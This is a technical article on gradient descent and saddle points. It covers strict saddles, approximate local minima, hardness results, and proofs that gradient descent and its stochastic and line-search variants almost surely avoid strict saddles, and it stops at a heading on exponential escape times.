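# Gradient descent and saddle points: almost sure convergence to local minima, exponential delays and the methods that avoid them

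## Critical points, saddles and approximate local minima

Gradient descent is an algorithm for minimising a function of many variables. From a starting point, it computes the direction in which the function rises fastest, takes a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The method goes back to Cauchy in the 1840s. Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, a variant that uses noisy estimates of the slope, are now the standard ways to fit machine-learning models, which can have millions of adjustable parameters.

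On a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, every point where the slope is zero is a global minimum, so a method that finds such a point has found a global minimum. Most functions in machine learning are not convex. They also have saddle points, where the slope is zero but the function falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent has no slope to follow at a saddle point.

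In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a non-degenerate saddle. But in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed smooth functions on which it needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to get past the saddles. Both results depend on what counts as a saddle and what counts as reaching a minimum.

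### Gradient descent and the descent lemma

Let f assign a real number to each point x of d-dimensional space. Its gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest ascent. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of f along d perpendicular directions, positive where f bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Plain gradient descent, with no noise, momentum or curvature information added, is the iteration

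xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ),

where η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate.

The safe step size depends on how quickly the gradient changes. A function f is ℓ-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For a twice-differentiable function, this is equivalent to every Hessian eigenvalue lying between −ℓ and ℓ. A function is ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz if ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where the norm of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. We write Δ = f(x₀) − inf f for the gap between the starting value and the lowest value f can approach. All the running times below assume that Δ is finite.

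Smoothness alone yields the basic guarantee. Integrating the gradient along the segment from x to y, and using the fact that it changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, gives

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (ℓ/2)‖y − x‖².

Now let y be the next iterate, x − η∇f(x). The middle term becomes −η‖∇f(x)‖² and the last becomes (η²ℓ/2)‖∇f(x)‖², so

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖².

The value falls for any step size below 2/ℓ, as long as the gradient is not zero. The choice η = 1/ℓ makes the guaranteed fall largest, and the result is the descent lemma:

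f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2ℓ).

An ε-stationary point is one where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε. While the gradient norm exceeds ε, each step lowers f by more than ε²/(2ℓ). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, so gradient descent reaches an ε-stationary point within about 2ℓΔ/ε² steps. With ℓ = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20,000 steps, and halving ε quadruples it. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) gives the classical bound as ℓΔ/ε², without the factor of 2 that follows from its own version of the lemma, but later results do not depend on this constant.

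The bound guarantees a small gradient at some step, but the final iterate may have a larger one, so an implementation has to keep track of the gradient norms. The bound is dimension-free, meaning that the dimension d does not appear in it. It also does not distinguish saddles from local minima. If gradient descent starts exactly at a saddle, it satisfies the guarantee at step zero and never moves.

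### A running example

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no point in some small ball around it has a lower value, a local maximum if none has a higher value, and a saddle point otherwise. A function of two variables that Lee and colleagues take from the optimisation literature shows how the Hessian helps to tell them apart:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

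The gradient of f is (x, y³ − y), which vanishes at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so f curves upwards in every direction and both points are local minima, each with the value −¼. At the origin the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Near the origin, f rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis as you move away from it, so the origin is a saddle.

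Gradient descent treats the two coordinates separately here. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η and sends y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. A start with y = 0 keeps y = 0 for ever, and the iterates slide along the x-axis into the saddle. From any other start in the strip |y| ≤ 1, with η below ½, the iterates go to one of the two minima. The stable set of the saddle, meaning all the starting points from which the algorithm converges to it, is therefore a single line within the strip, and a random start has probability zero of landing on a line. (Far outside the strip a step can overshoot and land exactly on the axis, which happens from the lines y = ±√(1 + 1/η), but these have no area either.)

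Gradient descent still takes time to leave the saddle if it starts slightly off the line. With η = 0.1 and a start at y = 0.001, y grows by about a tenth per step and needs almost 70 steps to reach 0.5. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value of y adds about 24 steps. The escape time is the number of steps an algorithm takes to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle.

The example also shows that the constants can be local. The entry 3y² − 1 is unbounded, so no single ℓ works on the whole plane. But on the strip |y| ≤ 1, ℓ = 2 and ρ = 6 are valid, and gradient descent with η ≤ ½ never leaves the strip once inside it.

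### Strict saddles and what second derivatives miss

The origin in the example is a strict saddle, meaning a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. An eigenvector of such an eigenvalue is a negative curvature direction, and a small step along it in either direction lowers f. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, singled out functions whose saddles are all strict, because a descent direction can always be found from the second derivatives at those saddles. By convention, the term also includes some local maxima, as Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) state explicitly in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*. This is harmless because a minimisation method should move away from both.

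A critical point that is not a strict saddle has a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue and is called a second-order stationary point. Every local minimum is a second-order stationary point, but the converse fails even for functions of one variable.

| Function | Second derivative at 0 | What the point 0 is | Second-order stationary? | Strict saddle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | local minimum | yes | no |
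| x⁴ | 0 | local minimum | yes | no |
| x³ | 0 | saddle | yes | no |
| −x⁴ | 0 | local maximum | yes | no |
| −x² | −2 | local maximum | no | yes |

The three middle rows have the same first and second derivatives at zero, but zero is a different kind of point in each, so no method that uses only the gradient and Hessian at that point can distinguish them. On x³, gradient descent converges to zero, a saddle that is not strict, from a whole interval of starting points just to the right of it. If every saddle and local maximum of a function is strict, only the x⁴ case of the three can occur, and the second-order stationary points are then exactly the local minima, as Du and colleagues note.

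In more than one variable, checking every straight line through a degenerate critical point for a descent direction is not enough to establish that the point is a local minimum. For example, the Hessian of (y − x²)(y − 2x²) at the origin has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the function has a local minimum there along every straight line through the origin. But the origin is not a local minimum, because the function equals −¼x⁴ along the parabola y = 1.5x², which runs between the zero sets of the two factors.

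### Why nobody asks for an exact local minimum

The natural remedy, demanding a true local minimum, is hard to apply because an efficient general test for one is unlikely to exist. In *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, Murty and Kabadi (1987) showed that checking whether a given point fails to be a local minimum is NP-complete for a class of quadratic functions under simple constraints. This makes it as hard as any of a large family of search problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They also extended the hardness result to unconstrained polynomials of degree four.

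The unconstrained case needs only a short construction, which Ahmadi and Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 14*, present in a few lines. Take a symmetric matrix M and form the polynomial

p(u) = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ uᵢ² uⱼ².

Every term of p has degree four, so the gradient and the Hessian both vanish at u = 0, and the origin is second-order stationary for every M. Scaling u by s multiplies p by s⁴, so if p is negative anywhere, it is also negative arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimum exactly when p is never negative. Substituting xᵢ = uᵢ² shows that this happens exactly when M is copositive, meaning that xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries.

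With two variables, one can see by inspection whether the origin is a minimum. If M has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, then p = (u₁² − u₂²)², so the origin is a minimum. If the off-diagonal entries are −2 instead, then p equals −2u⁴ along the line u₁ = u₂ = u, so the origin is not a minimum. There is no such shortcut with many variables. Murty and Kabadi proved that a fast test for copositivity would also give a fast way to solve the subset sum problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a target.

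Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, showed that an algorithm can check local minimality in polynomial time for polynomials of degree three or less. From degree four on, the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when all the coefficients are small numbers.

Even if checking whether a point is a local minimum is hard, finding one could still be easy, because an algorithm might steer towards a local minimum that is easy to verify. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis listed this question among seven open problems in the complexity of optimisation. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) answered it for quadratic functions over a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimiser there, or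 even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant. They also proved that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four has a local minimum at all is strongly NP-hard.

These are worst-case theorems, and the unconstrained instances are hard because the critical point is degenerate. The Hessian of p is zero there, so second derivatives cannot show whether the point is a local minimum. At other critical points, a routine eigenvalue computation detects a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian if there is one, and certifies a local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive. Strict saddles are therefore the part of the problem that an algorithm can hope to handle efficiently.

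### Approximate local minima

The target that most of the literature has adopted goes back to Nesterov and Polyak. An ε-second-order stationary point of a ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz function is a point x such that

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and no eigenvalue of ∇²f(x) is below −√(ρε).

"Approximate local minimum" is the usual short name, although by the tests above such a point need not be near a local minimum.

The threshold √(ρε) has the right units: the gradient is a value per length, ρ is a value per length cubed, and the square root of their product is a value per length squared, like the Hessian. It also has a geometric meaning. Suppose the Hessian at x has an eigenvalue −γ, and let v be a unit eigenvector for it, with its sign chosen so that f does not initially rise along v. A third-order Taylor bound gives

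f(x + sv) ≤ f(x) − γs²/2 + ρs³/6 for s ≥ 0.

At s = 2γ/ρ the right-hand side equals f(x) − ⅔γ³/ρ². Taking γ = √(ρε), if x fails the curvature test, then some point within distance 2√(ε/ρ) of x has a function value at least ⅔√(ε³/ρ) lower than f(x), even if the gradient at x is zero.

In the running example, with ρ = 6 on the strip, the saddle at the origin has curvature −1 and fails the curvature condition when √(6ε) < 1, that is, when ε < 1/6. For larger ε, the saddle counts as an approximate local minimum. When ε is above ℓ²/ρ, every point satisfies the curvature condition, because the Hessian of an ℓ-smooth function has no eigenvalue below −ℓ. For this reason, *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) and later work assume ε ≤ ℓ²/ρ.

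Ge and colleagues gave a condition under which approximate local minima lie close to true ones. It requires fixed positive numbers ε₀, γ, δ and α such that at every point the gradient has norm at least ε₀, or the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower, or a local minimum lies within distance δ and f has curvature at least α throughout the ball of radius 2δ around that minimum. If ε < ε₀ and √(ρε) < γ, the first two cases are impossible at an approximate local minimum, so it lies within δ of a true one.

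Researchers in this area measure running time in gradient queries, each of which returns the value and gradient of f at a chosen point. A step of gradient descent uses one query. "Polynomial time" means that the number of queries needed to reach an approximate local minimum is at most a polynomial in ℓ, ρ, Δ, 1/ε and d. Since ℓ, ρ and Δ may themselves grow with d, a bound in which d does not appear may still depend on dimension. Under this convention, ten times the precision may take a hundred times as many queries, whereas complexity theorists often require the running time to be polynomial in the number of digits in ε. By that stricter standard, even approximate stationary points are hard to find in general. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) recall in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that the problem is complete for PLS,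 a class of local-search problems.

### Problems in which every local minimum is global

Local minima can be poor solutions in general, but in a number of problems in statistics and signal processing, all local minima are global and all saddles are strict, so every second-order stationary point solves the problem. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix M that has no negative eigenvalues and whose largest eigenvalue λ₁ exceeds the next, λ₂. The objective is f(x) = ½‖xxᵀ − M‖², where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Its critical points satisfy Mx = ‖x‖²x, so they are zero and the eigenvectors of M, each scaled so that its squared length equals its eigenvalue. The two scaled copies of the leading eigenvector, which differ only in sign, are the global minima. At every other critical point, the curvature along the leading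 eigenvector is at most 2(λ₂ − λ₁), which is negative, so the point is a strict saddle.

Researchers have proved that harder problems have the same benign geometry under specific conditions. Matrix completion means filling in a low-rank matrix from a random sample of its entries, as a recommender system does with ratings. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, showed that with high probability every local minimum recovers a d × d matrix of the form ZZᵀ exactly. They require that no row of Z dominates, that the ratio of Z's largest to smallest singular value is bounded, that the objective includes a penalty on large rows, and that the sampling probability is at least 1/d times a polynomial in the rank, log d and the constants in those conditions. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (2017) extends the result to matrices that are not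 symmetric. Phase retrieval means recovering a signal with n entries from the magnitudes of linear measurements, without their signs or phases. *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) established the benign geometry for a least-squares objective, and Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*, proved that on the order of n log n random Gaussian measurements are enough to guarantee it. *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (2021) reduces this number to order n by using modified objectives. For tensor decomposition, Ge and colleagues designed an objective for splitting a four-dimensional array into components built from d perpendicular unit vectors, and showed that every local minimum is a valid decomposition.

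Symmetry explains much of the resemblance between these problems. Flipping the signs of a solution's components or reordering them gives an equally good solution, so d components allow 2ᵈ·d! equivalent solutions. As *From Symmetry to Geometry* (2020) describes for phase retrieval, the saddles lie near balanced mixtures of equivalent solutions, and the function curves downwards in directions that favour one solution over the others. Likewise, the saddle in the running example lies midway between two mirror-image minima. For deep neural networks, the case for seeking local minima relies more on experiments. Jin and colleagues cite empirical work in which the local minima that gradient methods find tend to perform well on test data.

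## Why gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle

In the running example, the starting points that lead to the saddle form a line within the strip, and a random start misses it. In 2016 Lee and colleagues proved that something similar holds at every strict saddle of a smooth function. Let f be twice continuously differentiable and ℓ-smooth, let x* be a strict saddle, and let 0 < η < 1/ℓ. If the distribution of x₀ has a density, then

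Pr(xₜ → x*) = 0.

The stable set of x* is a null set, meaning it has no d-dimensional volume, like a line in the plane or a surface in space. The proof first shows that the points whose iterates stay near the saddle forever form a null set. It then runs the iteration backwards to extend this result to starting points anywhere in the space.

### The quadratic case

Suppose f(x) = ½Σλᵢxᵢ², whose Hessian is diagonal with entries λᵢ, and let ℓ be the largest |λᵢ|. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the coordinate xᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. When η < 1/ℓ, this factor lies between 0 and 1 if λᵢ is positive, equals 1 if λᵢ is zero, and exceeds 1 if λᵢ is negative. The iterates therefore converge only if every coordinate with negative curvature starts at exactly zero. Such starting points form a subspace of dimension at most d − 1, which has measure zero. From any other starting point,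 the iterates diverge to infinity and f decreases without bound.

For example, curvatures of 1, 1 and −0.1 with η = 0.5 give the factors 0.5, 0.5 and 1.05. Starting from (1, 1, 10⁻⁶), the iterates come within about three millionths of the saddle in 20 steps, but the third coordinate keeps growing by 5% a step and reaches 1 at step 284. Lee and colleagues compare the process to power iteration, which finds a leading eigenvector by multiplying repeatedly by a matrix. Here the matrix is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, and the direction it amplifies most is the one with the most negative curvature.

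### Near a general saddle

Each step of gradient descent applies the map g(x) = x − η∇f(x). Its fixed points are the critical points of f, and its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, is I − η∇²f(x). The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1 − ηλᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ∇²f(x). At a strict saddle at least one λᵢ is negative, so at least one eigenvalue of the Jacobian exceeds 1.

Lee and colleagues base the local part of the proof on the centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems theory. By this theorem, there is a ball B around x* and a smooth surface W through x* such that any trajectory that never leaves B lies in W. The dimension of W is the number of non-negative Hessian eigenvalues at x*. At a strict saddle, that number is at most d − 1, so W is a null set.

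The full theorem also describes the shape of W, but here it is enough that W has no volume, and a short calculation proves that. Let −γ be the negative eigenvalue closest to zero. Take two points in B and split the difference between them into a part u along the negative curvature directions and a part v along the others. If g were exactly linear, a step would multiply ‖u‖ by at least 1 + ηγ and would not increase ‖v‖. Because the Hessian is continuous, we can choose B so small that the error in this linear picture is at most ¼ηγ times the distance between the two points. If ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖, that distance is at most 2‖u‖, so the new parts u′ and v′ satisfy

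‖u′‖ ≥ (1 + ½ηγ)‖u‖ and ‖v′‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + ½ηγ‖u‖ ≤ ‖u′‖.

The condition ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ thus still holds after the step, and ‖u‖ grows geometrically until one of the two trajectories leaves B. Two points that differ only along the negative curvature directions start with v = 0, so their trajectories cannot both stay in B forever. Each slice of B parallel to those directions therefore contains at most one point whose trajectory never leaves B, so the set of all such points has zero volume.

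### Running the iteration backwards

A random start may be far from the saddle, where this calculation does not apply. But if xₜ converges to x*, then from some step T onwards the iterates stay in B, so x_T lies in W. The starting point therefore belongs to the set of points that g carries into W in T steps. It remains to show that this set is null too, and here the proof uses the limit on the step size. For any two points x and y,

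‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − η‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − ηℓ)‖x − y‖.

Since 1 − ηℓ is positive, a gradient step never sends two different points to the same point. Undoing a step stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ηℓ) and volumes by a factor of at most (1 − ηℓ)⁻ᵈ, so a set of zero volume still has zero volume after undoing T steps.

T depends on the starting point and has no upper bound, but it is always a whole number. The stable set of x* therefore lies in a countable union of null sets, one for each T, so it is also null, which completes the proof.

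### Saddles that are not isolated

The same reasoning covers any countable collection of strict saddles, and isolated saddles are always countable. But in problems with symmetries, the saddles often form whole curves or surfaces. A union of uncountably many null sets can have positive volume, since every region is a union of single points, so Lee and colleagues left this case open. A few months later, Panageas and Piliouras (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* that the result holds there too.

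Each strict saddle is the centre of a ball of the kind described above. By Lindelöf's lemma, a standard result in topology, countably many of these balls cover all the strict saddles. A trajectory that converges to a strict saddle eventually stays in one of the selected balls, even if that ball is centred on a different saddle. The local argument still applies because it covers every trajectory that never leaves the ball, wherever it converges. The exceptional starting points therefore lie in a union of null sets indexed by two whole numbers, one for the ball and one for T.

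Panageas and Piliouras illustrate the result with f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z. Every point (½, w, 1 − w) is a strict saddle, with Hessian eigenvalues −2√2, 0 and 2√2. With a = x − ½ and b = y + z − 1, the function becomes 2ab − 1, and each gradient descent step maps (a, b) to (a − 2ηb, b − 4ηa) while leaving y − z unchanged. Starting points with b = √2a approach the line of saddles, and all others move away from it. The points that converge to a given saddle form a line, and together these lines form a plane, which has zero volume in three-dimensional space.

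### Other deterministic methods

In a joint 2017 paper, the two teams (Lee and colleagues) then proved a general theorem about any continuously differentiable map g whose Jacobian is invertible everywhere. A fixed point of g is unstable if the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1. The theorem states that the starting points from which repeated application of g converges to an unstable fixed point form a set of measure zero. To apply it to an algorithm, it is enough to check that the update map has an invertible Jacobian everywhere and that strict saddles are unstable fixed points of the map.

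| Method | Expanding eigenvalue at a strict saddle with curvature λ < 0 | Step sizes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 − ηλ | below 1/ℓ |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 + ηλ) | below 1/ℓ |
| Cyclic coordinate descent | above 1 in absolute value, no simple formula | below 1/(largest diagonal entry of the Hessian, in absolute value) |
| Gradient descent on a compact surface | 1 − ηλ, with λ measured along the surface | below a constant that depends on f and the surface |

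The proximal point method sets xₜ₊₁ to the minimiser of f(z) + ‖z − xₜ‖²/(2η) over z. Cyclic coordinate descent updates one coordinate at a time in a fixed order. Its step size limit can be much larger than 1/ℓ because it depends only on the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which can be far smaller than the Hessian's norm.

Coordinate descent is the hardest case because the Jacobian of a full sweep is not symmetric. Lee and colleagues apply the sweep repeatedly to a vector z that starts along a negative curvature direction, and they track zᵀHz, which starts negative. No single coordinate update raises it, and each full sweep multiplies it by at least 1 + ε for some fixed ε > 0. The vector must therefore grow geometrically, which is possible only if the Jacobian of the sweep has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value. They treat block coordinate descent the same way.

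The result also extends to mirror descent, which takes its gradient step in transformed coordinates. On the set of probability vectors, a common version multiplies each xᵢ by exp(−η∂f/∂xᵢ) and then rescales the vector so its entries add to 1.

### What happens when the premises fail

At a strict saddle, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the gradient descent update map expands in at least one direction. The function x³ has a saddle at zero that is not strict. Its update map, x − 3ηx², has derivative exactly 1 there, so the linearized map does not push nearby points away, and every start between 0 and 1/(3η) decreases steadily to the saddle.

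It matters that the starting distribution has a density, because a distribution without one can put all its probability on the exceptional set. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) uses the function ½(1 − xy)² as a minimal model of a neural network, with two weights and one data point. The function has a strict saddle at the origin, with curvatures 1 and −1. Suppose a program draws x at random and sets y = −x. Each step then multiplies both weights by 1 − η(1 + x²), so if η(1 + x²) is below 1 at the start, the iterates converge to the saddle. Drawing the two weights independently from a distribution with a density avoids this problem.

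The theorem assumes a single smoothness constant ℓ for the whole space, which even cubic polynomials do not have. Panageas and Piliouras weaken this assumption by requiring only that f be ℓ-smooth on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves once inside. The running example meets this condition on the strip |y| < 1.

The theorem excludes convergence to a strict saddle but does not guarantee convergence to anything else. The iterates may diverge to infinity, as in the quadratic case, or keep moving without converging, perhaps returning repeatedly to the neighbourhood of a saddle. Lee and colleagues give two conditions that rule this out.

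The iterates converge if, for example, f has isolated critical points and the set where f ≤ c is closed and bounded for every c. The second condition holds whenever f(x) tends to infinity as ‖x‖ does. The iterates then stay in a bounded region, and by the descent lemma their steps shrink to zero, so they cannot keep moving between separate critical points and must converge to one of them.

The other condition allows for continuous families of critical points. It requires the iterates to stay bounded and f to satisfy the Łojasiewicz inequality near each critical point x*,

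‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ m|f(x) − f(x*)|ᵃ, with m > 0 and 0 ≤ a < 1,

which prevents the gradient from fading too quickly compared with the function value. All analytic functions, meaning those that equal a convergent power series around each point, satisfy it. To see how it works, let hₜ = f(xₜ) − f(x*). Each step lowers h by at least ½‖∇f(xₜ)‖·‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖. Since the function h¹⁻ᵃ is concave, it follows that

hₜ¹⁻ᵃ − hₜ₊₁¹⁻ᵃ ≥ (1 − a)hₜ⁻ᵃ(hₜ − hₜ₊₁) ≥ ½m(1 − a)‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖.

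Summing over all steps shows that the path has finite length, so the iterates converge. If every critical point of f is either a local minimum or a strict saddle, the limit is almost surely a local minimum.

### Steps larger than 1/ℓ

Neural network training may not satisfy the theorem's requirement that the step size η be below 1/ℓ. The constant ℓ is usually unknown and may not exist. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar describe experiments in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue along the training path settles near 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. Since ℓ is at least as large as that eigenvalue, the step size is then about twice the theorem's limit or more.

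The proof needs the step-size limit only for the backward steps. If η equals 1/λ for some Hessian eigenvalue λ at x, then the Jacobian I − η∇²f(x) is singular. If this happens throughout a region, one step can map the whole region into a null set. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) gives an example in two variables. Its function equals ½(x₁² − x₂²) when ‖x‖ < 1 and ½‖x‖² when ‖x‖ > 2, with a smooth transition in between. With η = 1, gradient descent from any point with ‖x‖ > 2 reaches the strict saddle at the origin in one step.

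Such step sizes are rare, however. Musat and Boumal proved that for any twice continuously differentiable f, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant η > 0, with no upper limit on η and no smoothness constant. For a fixed x, the determinant of the Jacobian I − η∇²f(x) is a polynomial in η of degree at most d. It equals 1 at η = 0, so it is not identically zero and has at most d roots. The pairs (x, η) with a singular Jacobian therefore form a null set. Fixing η instead shows that, for almost every η, the Jacobian is singular only on a null set of points. By a theorem of Ponomarev, this condition is necessary and sufficient for preimages of null sets under a continuously differentiable map to be null. Near the saddle, Musat and Boumal use an older version of the centre-stable manifold theorem that does not require the Jacobian to be invertible there.

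In their example, changing η from 1 to 0.99 is enough to make the iterates leave the saddle unless their second coordinate is exactly zero. A start at distance 10 from the origin lands at distance 0.1, and from there the second coordinate nearly doubles at each step. Musat and Boumal recall that Schaeffer and McCalla raised the step-size limit from 1/ℓ to 2/ℓ in 2020, provided that the points with a singular Jacobian form a null set containing no strict saddle. This condition is hard to check for a given function, and the new argument removes it for almost every step size.

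Many implementations choose the step size by line search at each iteration. The Armijo backtracking rule starts from a trial step ᾱ and multiplies it by a fixed factor τ < 1 until the step α lowers f by at least rα‖∇f(x)‖², for a chosen r between 0 and 1. A small change in x can change how many times the step is reduced, so the update map is discontinuous and the centre-stable manifold theorem does not apply to it.

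Musat and Boumal change the rule only when the gradient norm is below a chosen threshold, by starting the next search from the last accepted step size instead of from ᾱ. If the iterates converge to a saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below the threshold, and from then on the step size can never increase. Near the saddle, every sufficiently small step passes the test, so the step size eventually becomes constant and the result for constant steps applies. Each earlier iteration used one of countably many maps, with step sizes ᾱ, τᾱ, τ²ᾱ and so on. For almost every ᾱ, the preimage of a null set under each of these maps is also null. This proves saddle avoidance for the modified rule on Euclidean space and on many curved spaces, such as the sphere. The proof does not cover the standard Armijo rule, because its step sizes may never become constant.

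With a large step size η, gradient descent can avoid saddles and still fail to reach a minimum, because a minimum with a Hessian eigenvalue λ above 2/η is also an unstable fixed point (1 − ηλ is below −1). Panageas and Piliouras used this to show that if the largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds γ at every local minimum, gradient descent can reach local minima from almost every start only if η < 2/γ. For ½(1 − xy)², the minima are the points with xy = 1, where the larger Hessian eigenvalue is x² + y², which is at least 2. When η < 1, minima with x² + y² < 2/η can attract nearby starts. When η > 1, every minimum is unstable, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved that almost no start leads to one.

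All the results so far assume that f has continuous second derivatives. This fails for neural networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative inputs by zero and so have a kink. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, extended the backward part of the argument to such networks by proving that, for almost every step size, undoing a gradient step sends null sets to null sets. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers with piecewise analytic activations, for any fixed data and any analytic loss. It also covers each step of stochastic training, where the gradient is computed on a subset of the data. The main difficulty is showing that the training loss is analytic outside a null set of weights. Composing functions does not preserve this property in general, so they prove it layer by layer,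 using the structure of the network.

A one-dimensional example from Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar shows what goes wrong at an exceptional step size. The function is ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2 and θ² elsewhere. With η = 0.5, every start with |θ| > 2 lands on zero, a local maximum, in one step. With η = 0.25, the same step only halves θ. Proving that training avoids saddles also requires the local part of the argument, which assumes continuous second derivatives around the saddle. This assumption holds for strict saddles in smooth regions of the loss but not for critical points on a kink. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar expect the result to hold for recurrent networks as well, but their method does not extend to them.

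### Noisy iterations

With noise in the gradient, avoidance no longer depends on a random start. Stochastic gradient descent follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜ(∇f(xₜ) + zₜ),

where zₜ is a random error with mean zero. Pemantle in 1990, and Brandière and Duflo in 1996, proved that such schemes almost surely do not converge to a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and no zero eigenvalue. The second requirement excludes continuous families of saddles, because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the family. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, removed it. They consider smooth connected sets of strict saddles on which the non-zero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and they proved that from any starting point the probability of converging to such a set is zero.

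The assumptions are that the step size shrinks like 1/tᵖ for some p between 0 and 1, that f has bounded gradients, and that the noise z is bounded and acts in every direction. The last condition means that there is a constant c > 0 such that E[max(⟨z, u⟩, 0)] ≥ c at every point and for every unit vector u. The step size has to shrink for the question to be meaningful, because with a constant step and persistent noise the iterates do not converge anywhere.

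The core of the proof is a lemma of Pemantle's, which *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Liu and Yuan, 2023) states for p above ½. It concerns a non-negative random quantity S, which here measures the distance from the centre-stable surface. Suppose that each step changes S by at most a constant times ηₜ, that S can drift towards zero on average only when it is already within a constant times ηₜ of zero, and that the noise raises the expected value of S² by at least a constant times ηₜ² per step. Then S almost surely does not converge to zero. The noise after step t has a combined size of order t^(½−p), about √t times the size of a single step. This is enough to push the iterate off the surface however late it arrives, and the negative curvature then carries it away.

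Liu and Yuan also drop the assumption of bounded gradients, which even a quadratic function violates. They require the noisy gradients to be bounded only on bounded regions. They prove the same result for stochastic versions of two momentum methods, the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method.

Randomised coordinate descent updates one randomly chosen coordinate at each step. All partial derivatives are zero at a saddle, so the algorithm stays there whichever coordinate it picks, and it again needs a random start. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, proved that for almost every combination of starting point and coordinate sequence, the iterates do not converge to a strict saddle. They assume a step size below the inverse of a global bound on the Hessian norm, and a Hessian that is Lipschitz near each strict saddle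 and has no zero eigenvalues at it.

### No bound on time

Neither the theorem nor its proof bounds how long gradient descent takes to leave a saddle. A null set stays null under any number of backward steps, but gradient descent can also be delayed for a long time by passing close to W without hitting it. The points this close to W fill a thin layer of positive volume. Each backward step can multiply that volume by up to (1 − ηℓ)⁻ᵈ, which is 2ᵈ when η = 1/(2ℓ). So the proof allows a layer that is negligible near the saddle to grow, after many backward steps, into a large share of the starting region.

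A single saddle causes only a logarithmic delay, as in the running example. On a quadratic, gradient descent that starts at distance u from the stable set, along a direction of curvature −γ, needs about ln(1/u)/ln(1 + ηγ) steps to reach distance 1. When there are many saddles, the distance from each one's stable set depends on how the iterates left the previous saddle, and a density for the starting point does not control it. Lee and colleagues derive convergence rates from the Łojasiewicz inequality, geometric when the exponent a ≤ ½ and polynomial otherwise, but these describe only the final approach to a minimum. The theorem is therefore consistent with the functions of Du and colleagues, on which gradient descent does not converge to any saddle but still takes exponentially many steps to get past them.

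## How escaping saddles can take exponential time

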